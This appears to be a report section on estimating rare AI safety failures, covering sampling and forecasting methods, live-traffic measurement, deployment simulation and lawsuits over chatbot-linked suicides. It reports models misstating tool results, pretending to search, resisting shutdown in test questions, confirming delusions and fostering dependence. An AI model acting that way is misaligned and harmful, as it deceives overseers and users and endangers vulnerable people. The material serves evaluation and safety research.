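The less safe version may fail in different ways from the real model. Suppose the real model in the example also gives a harmful answer C with probability 1 in 10,000, but the less safe version gives it only once in a million. The true probability of harm is then 2 in 10,000. In more than 99.9% of runs, answer C would not appear among the 500 samples, and the estimate would be about half the true value. If it did appear, its weight of 100 would raise the estimate to about 20%. The average over many runs is still correct, but a developer who runs the method once will almost certainly get an underestimate and see no sign of a problem.

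Grading mistakes can also distort the estimate more than in direct sampling. In the example, safe answers have a weight of about 1.67, thousands of times the weight of the harmful ones. If the grader wrongly flagged one in every 300 safe answers, the estimate would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.0034, more than 30 times too high. Researchers can guard against this by manually checking the few flagged answers with the largest weights. A grader that overlooks a whole type of harm is harder to correct, because every estimate would leave that harm out.

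The method also requires the model's weights, both to create the less safe version and to calculate the probability of each answer, so outside researchers can only use it on open models.

To estimate the risk over a whole conversation, the method would also need a simulated user and would have to multiply the weights across all replies. The resulting weights would probably vary even more, so long conversations might need many more samples.

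### Estimating without a less safe version

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Angell et al., 2026) uses a random search that favors answers with a high score for the behavior, instead of building a second model. Its experiments measured the readability of children's stories, not safety.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw every token from the original model. They start many answers at once, pause at regular intervals, and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They then copy answers in the small groups that seem more likely to turn harmful and drop some from the large groups that seem less likely to, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps the same total probability.

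For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look likely to become harmful, and together they have a weight of 0.01. The researchers could replace them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and continue each copy independently. If 50 of these turned out harmful and no other answers did, the estimate would be 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%. Sorting the answers badly makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

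The best version of this method sorts unfinished answers first by the model's internal activity and later by a harm score, so it still needs access to the model's internals. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per run, its errors were 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But these failures were not very rare, with probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8%. At 3.8%, plain counting would also have worked, because 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 39 failures.

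A test on a much smaller model used a rarer event, with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The best version's average estimate over 40 runs was within about 1% of the reference value, but the spread between runs was larger than that value. Liu and colleagues estimate that this version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

Their method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In one test on the small model, they widened the definition after collecting the answers, which made harmful answers six to seven times as common. When they reused the old answers, their estimate was off by 1% to 14%, depending on how the method sorted the answers. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because that method had concentrated its samples on answers that were harmful under the old definition. Developers do widen their definitions, as OpenAI did when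 it added emotional reliance to its standard tests.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 becomes five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The method keeps the tenth of the samples closest to failure, generates more like them, and repeats. This takes about 100,000 samples, while direct sampling with a 10% error takes about 10 million. The hard part is measuring how close a harmless conversation is to failure. Wang and colleagues use the internal activity of a safety classifier for this, and correct the result with labeled examples.

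### Forecasting the worst inputs

Importance sampling estimates the risk from inputs the developer already has. After release, users will send many more, and some will probably be worse than any tested. Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst will be by extrapolating the pattern among the worst inputs tested.

With 1,000 tested inputs, the highest elicitation probability is a rough estimate of the level that one input in 1,000 reaches. The developer wants to know what level one input in 100,000 will reach. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

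score = −log(−log *p*)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with *p* and can be any real number, while *p* stays between 0 and 1. Extending a straight line through the scores therefore never gives a probability above 1.

The line comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume it is the one called Gumbel. The share of inputs with a score above *s* is then approximately

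*S*(*s*) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(*s* − μ)/β))

when *s* is high, where μ and β are constants that set the distribution's position and spread. For high scores, the inner exponential is a very small number, and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. This simplifies the formula to

log *S*(*s*) ≈ −(*s* − μ)/β

Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one input in *n* exceeds. By definition, *S*(*Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*, and the logarithm of 1/*n* is −log *n*. Substituting this gives

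*Q*(*n*) ≈ μ + β log *n*

So each time *n* grows tenfold, the score rises by the same amount. (The corresponding equation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* appears to have the wrong sign on one constant.) Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of *n*.

Suppose one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The table extends the line through these two points.

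| Share of inputs | Elicitation probability | −log *p* | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 |

The score rises by about 0.41 per row, which means −log *p* is divided by 1.5 each time. A developer who drew one answer to each of 1,000 such inputs would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast implies that, on one input in 100,000, the model would fail about once in 60 tries.

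Errors in the measured values produce proportionally larger errors in the forecast. If the probability in the second row were 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for one input in 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers made forecasts from as few as 100 of these requests and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. For aggregate risk, they simulated up to 500,000 requests by drawing repeatedly from the same pool.

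They also tried a simpler log-normal baseline, which assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve. It fits the curve to every tested input, so typical inputs mostly determine the fit, whereas the extreme-value method uses only the worst inputs. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
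|---|---:|---:|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method's estimates of the worst input's failure rate were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. The method underestimated that rate 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

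The extreme-value forecasts for the worst input were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of about 3.5 orders of magnitude or more. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but some were badly wrong, and a developer would not know in advance whether a given forecast was one of those.

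Testing more inputs made the extreme-value method more accurate but barely affected the baseline. In forecasts for 10,000 requests, raising the number of tested inputs from 100 to 1,000 reduced the extreme-value method's error from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude and the baseline's from 2.10 to 2.03. With 100 tested inputs, the extreme-value method was no more accurate than the baseline in forecasts for 10,000 requests, but it was more accurate in forecasts for 20,000 or more.

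In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers. The real risk is higher because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled many answers and checked each for a key word. Their forecasts for the worst input had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst tested input would remain the worst. But these forecasts covered at most 10,000 requests, and the substances involved were ones where some failures were common enough to find by sampling.

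The method also worked on prompts that didn't ask for anything harmful. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown, to multiple-choice questions. For the worst system prompt on a single question, the method's error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

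No forecast extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Going from 1,000 test conversations to the hypothetical service's 100 million a day would require five. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but checking that directly would mean generating and testing millions or billions of requests. They also chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so a developer should check whether its own results fall on a line.

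### Combining the two methods

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences because sampling enough answers to thousands of inputs takes a lot of compute. Importance sampling could reduce the compute needed. Angell and colleagues tried it on the 7,725 paraphrases from their earlier experiment, using the estimated risks of 30% of the paraphrases to predict the highest risk among the other 70%.

They did this without fitting a line. If a share *F* of the tested inputs has an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new inputs exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. For example, if 1% of tested inputs exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 300 new inputs will is about 95%. This method can't forecast elicitation probabilities higher than the highest one among the tested inputs, which is the main reason to use the extreme-value line.

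The predictions matched the results closely, but the test was easier than it sounds because almost every "unseen" input was a rewording of a request the researchers had already measured. Each request had 25 paraphrases, which the researchers split at random, so the chance that none of them landed in the tested 30% was 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500. A harder test would put all the paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split.

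### When future inputs differ from the tests

The methods estimate different things and depend on different assumptions.

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test run | An upper limit on the average failure rate | Many independent tests | Similar tests make the limit too low |
| Importance sampling | The elicitation probability of each tested input | Model weights and a less safe version | It can miss failures that the less safe version rarely produces |
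| Extreme-value forecasting | The risk from the worst inputs in a larger set | Elicitation probabilities for hundreds of inputs or more | The worst inputs may not follow the line |

All of these methods need a grader that recognizes the failure. To use their results to predict what will happen after release, a developer also has to assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and did not study what happens when it is false. In that case, an importance sampling estimate remains correct for the tested request but may have little relevance to what users send.

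The assumption can fail even if the model never changes. Suppose the invented service passed 1,000 tests without a failure, so its upper limit was 300 failures a day. Then a new kind of difficult conversation appears, perhaps because of an online trend, and makes up 1% of the 100,000 difficult conversations each day. If the model fails in half of these, the service has 500 more failures a day. The test results are still valid for the population they measured, which did not include these conversations.

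Releasing a model can change what people send it. Users who find that a new model gives better medical advice may ask it harder medical questions, and attackers adapt to its defenses.

Wang and colleagues make part of this assumption explicit by stating what share of users is adversarial and estimating the failure rate across all users. Suppose a model fails once in a million replies to ordinary users and once in 100 replies to adversarial ones. If one user in 1,000 is adversarial and all users send the same number of messages, the overall rate is about 1.1 in 100,000. If the adversarial share rises to one in 100, the overall rate rises to about 10 in 100,000, roughly nine times the rate forecast from the old share.

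In their experiments, the average error was 2.6% when at least one user in 1,000 was adversarial. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so nobody knows the true rates that precisely. The method also did well on a second style of attack, but only after the researchers recalibrated it with labeled examples of that style, which a developer won't have for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

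Developers could instead use software to search for inputs that cause failures. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too unusual to occur in practice and can miss common ones. This kind of search doesn't produce a failure rate, but it can find problems that are missing from a sample of past conversations.

For many risks, Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will resemble future ones, so they suggest building test sets from earlier use or a small trial release. Deployment simulation similarly uses a new model to replay real conversations. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. A developer could then notice a gradual change in queries, although a sudden change might cause many failures before the developer updated the forecast.

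## Measurements from real conversations

Developers can check tests and forecasts against people's real conversations with a released model. These conversations also show how many users are at risk. But the conversations that matter are rare and private, so they are hard to count, and outsiders know little beyond what the developers publish.

### How many people are at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of three kinds of risk.

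| Possible signs of | Users in a week | Messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that the percentages represent about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent, 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of unhealthy attachment. Some people belong to more than one group, so the three numbers can't be added.

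These figures are prevalences, so they measure how many people are at risk, not how often the model fails. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan counts toward the 0.15% even if every reply is excellent.

The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The share of users under the broader definition would be higher than 0.15%.

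We can't tell from a weekly figure how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, to over 60 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI warned that its estimates were initial and might change significantly as its definitions, methods and users change.

### Why rare messages are hard to count

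Suppose 0.05% of messages are risky, and a classifier has 99% sensitivity (recall) and 99% specificity, meaning it leaves 99% of harmless messages unflagged. Out of a million messages, 500 are risky and the classifier flags 495 of them. It also flags 9,995 of the 999,500 harmless ones. Its precision is 495/10,490, or about 4.7%. A developer who just counted the flags would conclude that 1.05% of messages are risky, about 21 times the true share.

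If the developer knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the count:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In this example, the correction gives (1.049% − 1%) / (99% − 1%), or 0.05%, which is the true value. But the developer needs to know the error rates very precisely. If the false-positive rate were really 1.05% and the developer assumed 1%, the estimate would be about 0.10%, twice the true value.

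Reviewers can estimate these error rates by reading random samples of messages. In the example, reviewers who read 1,000 of the flagged messages would find about 47 risky ones, which implies about 490 among all the flagged messages. Estimating how many the classifier missed is harder, because only five of the 989,510 unflagged messages are risky, and a random 1,000 of them would almost certainly contain none. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none would still be consistent with nearly 3,000 missed messages. Reviewers can learn more by reading extra messages that the classifier almost flagged, where misses are more likely, and then adjusting for the uneven sampling.

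Stamatis and colleagues used several of these checks on the mental health chatbot Ash. An automated grader read each of 20,000 conversations four times. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the grader had flagged but Ash's classifier had missed. They confirmed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 of these. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot had still pointed the user to crisis resources. The other three are the failures mentioned at the start.

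To find cases the grader had missed, clinicians also blindly reviewed 600 random conversations. Six contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The grader had flagged all six, along with five that had no such signs, so its precision was 55% and its specificity was 99.2%. The precision is this high because such conversations are fairly common on Ash, at about 1%. At ChatGPT's estimated prevalence of 0.05%, a grader with the same specificity would have a precision of about 6%.

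Six cases are too few to show that the grader misses almost nothing. The 95% range for its sensitivity is 54% to 100%, and at 54% the three known failures would imply about 5.5 in total. That estimate assumes that the grader detects failures as reliably as it detects other risky conversations. The random sample doesn't depend on this assumption, but finding no failures in it shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.5%, which is 100 of the 20,000 conversations.

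### Failure rates in live traffic

OpenAI also estimated how much ChatGPT's failures had fallen since the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Responses that did not fully comply with the desired behavior became 65% less frequent both in difficult mental health conversations and for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less frequent for emotional reliance. OpenAI attributes the drop for suicide and self-harm to added safeguards as well as the new model. The drops for mental health and emotional reliance are smaller than those on the hard-case sets, where failures fell by 89% and 94% respectively.

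OpenAI did not publish the failure rates behind these percentages, so we can't tell how many failures remain.

The number of failures can also fall by less than the rate if more people use the product. Suppose ChatGPT grows from 800 million to 1.2 billion weekly users, while prevalence and use per person stay the same. Then

failures after / failures before = (1 − 0.65) × (1.2 billion / 800 million) = 0.525

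The number of failures would then fall by about 47% instead of 65%. If each person also sent 50% more messages, it would fall by about 21%. Some of this growth has already happened. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. With that many users, the number of failures would fall by about 61%.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

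Live traffic only reveals a model's failure rate after release. Deployment simulation is meant to predict it beforehand. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to and including each chosen message, and delete what came after.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
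4. Fix the instructions for the automated graders, and use them to measure how often each known kind of failure occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It included only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer, and only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so the results may not apply to those.

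The main test used GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of failure before its release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the live results. The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for six of the 20 kinds.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
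| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts for violent wrongdoing and tool results were nearly perfect, although both rates had changed a lot since GPT-5.2. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times as common as predicted. The forecast also missed the rise in emotional dependence, which was three times as common as predicted.

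Some of these differences may be due to chance. If the self-harm forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, it rested on only about 11 unsafe replies. A count that small could easily be off by a factor of two, so chance alone could explain the forecast's apparent error.

Dividing these failure rates by the prevalence of each risk does not show how often ChatGPT fails people who need help. For emotional dependence, dividing 32.1 failures per 100,000 responses by 30 messages per 100,000 gives an impossible failure rate of 107%. The two figures aren't comparable because the grader counts any reply that encourages dependence, even if the user has shown no sign of attachment, and because the figures come from different months, models and groups of users.

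Live results can also move in the opposite direction from test results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that in a set of adversarial simulated conversations, policy violations related to emotional reliance fell from 4.7% of responses for GPT-5.2 to 1.5% for GPT-5.4. In live traffic, the rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. More people may have been having emotional conversations with GPT-5.4, or the model may have encouraged dependence in ordinary conversations that the test didn't cover.

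### How good the forecasts were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the releases, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues found that it predicted the direction correctly for 84% of failures whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the 13 such changes where OpenAI also had scores on hard prompts, the simulation gave the correct direction 12 times, compared with seven for the hard-prompt scores.

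But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of the simplest forecast, which was that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and in eight of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially. A forecast is most useful in those cases, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

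The simulation also beat forecasts based on hard prompts for six of nine kinds of failure. However, Williams and colleagues had to correct a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the live data, so they say this result should not count as a confirmed prediction.

Even a perfect forecast would go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from system prompt updates, which OpenAI can make without releasing a new model. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

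One advantage of replay is that models rarely classify replayed conversations as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled about 5% of the real ones and about 5% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. Those evaluations mostly involved coding, exam questions or attempts to provoke misconduct, so a simulated crisis might be harder to recognize as a test.

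### What replay can miss

Replay gives the new model a conversation that an older model helped to shape. Suppose a man writes 40 messages about his belief that his neighbors are spying on him, and the old model agrees with him throughout. The replay inserts the new model at the 41st message. If the new model had been replying from the start, it might have questioned the belief at the third message, and the man might not have written the later ones. In that case, the replay tests the new model on a difficult situation that it would have prevented, so the replay may overestimate the failure rate.

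Replaying old conversations can also underestimate the risk. A warmer model might keep a lonely user talking for hours, when the old model's replies led that user to leave after a few minutes. The old conversation ends before any dependence develops, so it has no later turns to replay. The simulation also generates only one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to it.

After release, developers can estimate how much it matters that the conversations came from an older model. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write replies both in GPT-5.2's old conversations and in its own. The software was the same, so apart from chance, any difference in failure rates had to come from the conversations. The largest difference for any kind of failure was a factor of about 2.5. Most of the biggest forecast errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came instead from differences between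 the simulation software and the real product, which should be easier to fix. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

This is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related. A model with a very different personality or new abilities could change conversations much more.

Replay also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion responses a day, a failure slightly rarer than that could happen nearly 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Extreme-value forecasting and importance sampling are designed for rates this low.

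A new kind of failure has to be more common than a known one for the automatic search to rule it out. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000, assuming the search always notices a problem that appears at least ten times. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but they had no other new kind of misbehavior to test it on.

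### Distorted beliefs and decisions in Claude conversations

A response can also harm someone slowly, by encouraging a false belief or by making decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation.

The researchers looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation might distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgments with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on each form. It also rated conditions that might make the harm more likely, such as the user's vulnerability.

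The most common of the three severe ratings was for severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each applied to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In about one conversation in 300, there were signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

The rating for reality distortion is the closest of these to a failure rate, because it depends on what the model said. A severe rating means, for example, that Claude confirmed a delusion or gave fabricated information. In some conversations, it repeatedly endorsed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. The severe ratings for moral judgments and actions mainly describe how much the user delegates to the model, and vulnerability describes only the user.

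Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowered the overall rate considerably.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million sampled), users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018% (about 270), users had acted against their values, such as by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

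The researchers consider these two rates lower bounds, because many people who regret something never return to the chat to mention it. But grading mistakes could make the estimates too high or too low. On a set of conversations that people had also rated, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rating. The scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one, so this result doesn't show that the severe rates are accurate. The first filter also removed a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise.

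The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential increased, particularly around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. The share also increased within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics can't fully explain the trend. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. They may also have sent less feedback about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would make other problems a larger share of the feedback.

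Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. The same was true of conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not of those in which they regretted an action. A developer who waited for complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations, and training on users' ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test a preference model, a reward model that predicts which replies people prefer. It neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

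### What outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's prevalence estimates or its reported reductions of 65% to 80%, because the company published neither the data nor enough detail about the method to repeat the calculation. Its February 2026 update described new tests with simulated conversations but gave no newer prevalence or failure rates.

The deployment simulation results deserve more confidence, because Williams and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and reported where those predictions failed. Outsiders still can't repeat the analysis, because the conversations are private. In the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI predicted that the new model would misrepresent its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against live traffic, because the simulation software had changed too much since it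 made them.

The rates for Claude also come from data that only Anthropic can examine. But Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own product.

OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. To see how well outsiders could do without that evidence, Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The conversations came from people who had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

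The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers would also not see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect some kinds of deception. Without it, the average error for those kinds of deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

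An outside group could therefore use public conversations to find large differences between models. It would probably have more trouble studying conversations about suicide and psychosis, because people may be less likely to talk about a crisis if they know that strangers will read their chats.

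## Lawsuits and incident reports

Conversations with chatbots about suicide are usually private, but some families have included them in court filings. A detailed case can show what a failure rate can't, such as how the replies changed over months and which safeguards activated. If a chatbot recommends a crisis line in January but no longer does in June, the average for the year won't show the change.

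A complaint contains one side's allegations, which a court may later accept or reject. OpenAI has admitted some general problems with ChatGPT, but that doesn't establish what happened to a particular user.

### Raine, Carrier and Lines

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Their lawyer says that the conversations went on for months and that ChatGPT answered Adam's questions about methods.

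OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025), the company blames improper use of ChatGPT and points out that its terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT just as the company had programmed it to work.

A breach of the terms may affect OpenAI's legal liability, but it doesn't determine whether ChatGPT failed, because ChatGPT's training to withhold self-harm instructions only matters when someone asks for them. OpenAI has acknowledged that safety training can weaken in long conversations, which fits the family's account, but it was describing ChatGPT in general, not Adam's conversations.

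In June 2026, Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice, in July 2025. She alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in 18 months and that OpenAI never alerted a crisis service or the family. ChatGPT's replies seem to have changed over that time. According to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, it at first advised Alice to talk to someone she trusted, consider therapy and call a crisis line. More than a year later, on the night before she died, Alice was reluctant to call one, and ChatGPT allegedly told her it would not press the matter.

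If this account is right, ChatGPT's safety training worked at least once and later failed. The missing alerts are a separate problem. In August 2025, the month after Alice died, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police. If the same policy applied while Alice was using ChatGPT, OpenAI had no alert system for cases like hers that could fail, so a failure rate would not include the missing alerts.

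Hamit (2026) reports in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* that an OpenAI spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Carrier wants damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm. Such a rule would have prevented the last exchange, but it might also have cut off the early one in which ChatGPT recommended a crisis line.

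Michael Lines, a 34-year-old with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt, sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*, he alleges that conversations with ChatGPT in 2025 turned a manic episode into a delusion that lasted weeks. ChatGPT allegedly agreed that he was a religious figure and later claimed to be divine itself. OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support.

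Lines also says he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was taking medication for bipolar disorder. If he did, ChatGPT had the context it needed but failed to use it.

### Where the cases stand

In February 2026, a judge in San Francisco granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines'. Coordination lets one judge manage similar cases from several California counties. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge could be assigned. OpenAI supported coordination, but Matthew Raine opposed it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original request concern deaths and two involve minors.

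By June, the coordinated proceeding had grown to 18 families' lawsuits, according to Carrier's lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more in San Francisco on October 14, and that the organization expects them to join the proceeding.

A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His mother's estate sued in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit duplicated the state one, but in April 2026 a federal judge let both continue. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death is not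 necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's.

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten counts include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that one count depended on a federal children's privacy law. By mid-September a federal judge had sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

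Eight more states filed their own suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix wrote four days later that nine state courts were due to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

The coordination order, the April ruling and the return of Florida's case all concern which court should hear a case and how it should proceed. No judge decided in any of them whether ChatGPT was defective or caused anyone's death.

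### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In May, it acknowledged that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic" and that the company had failed to catch this before launch. OpenAI withdrew the update and took further steps against sycophancy.

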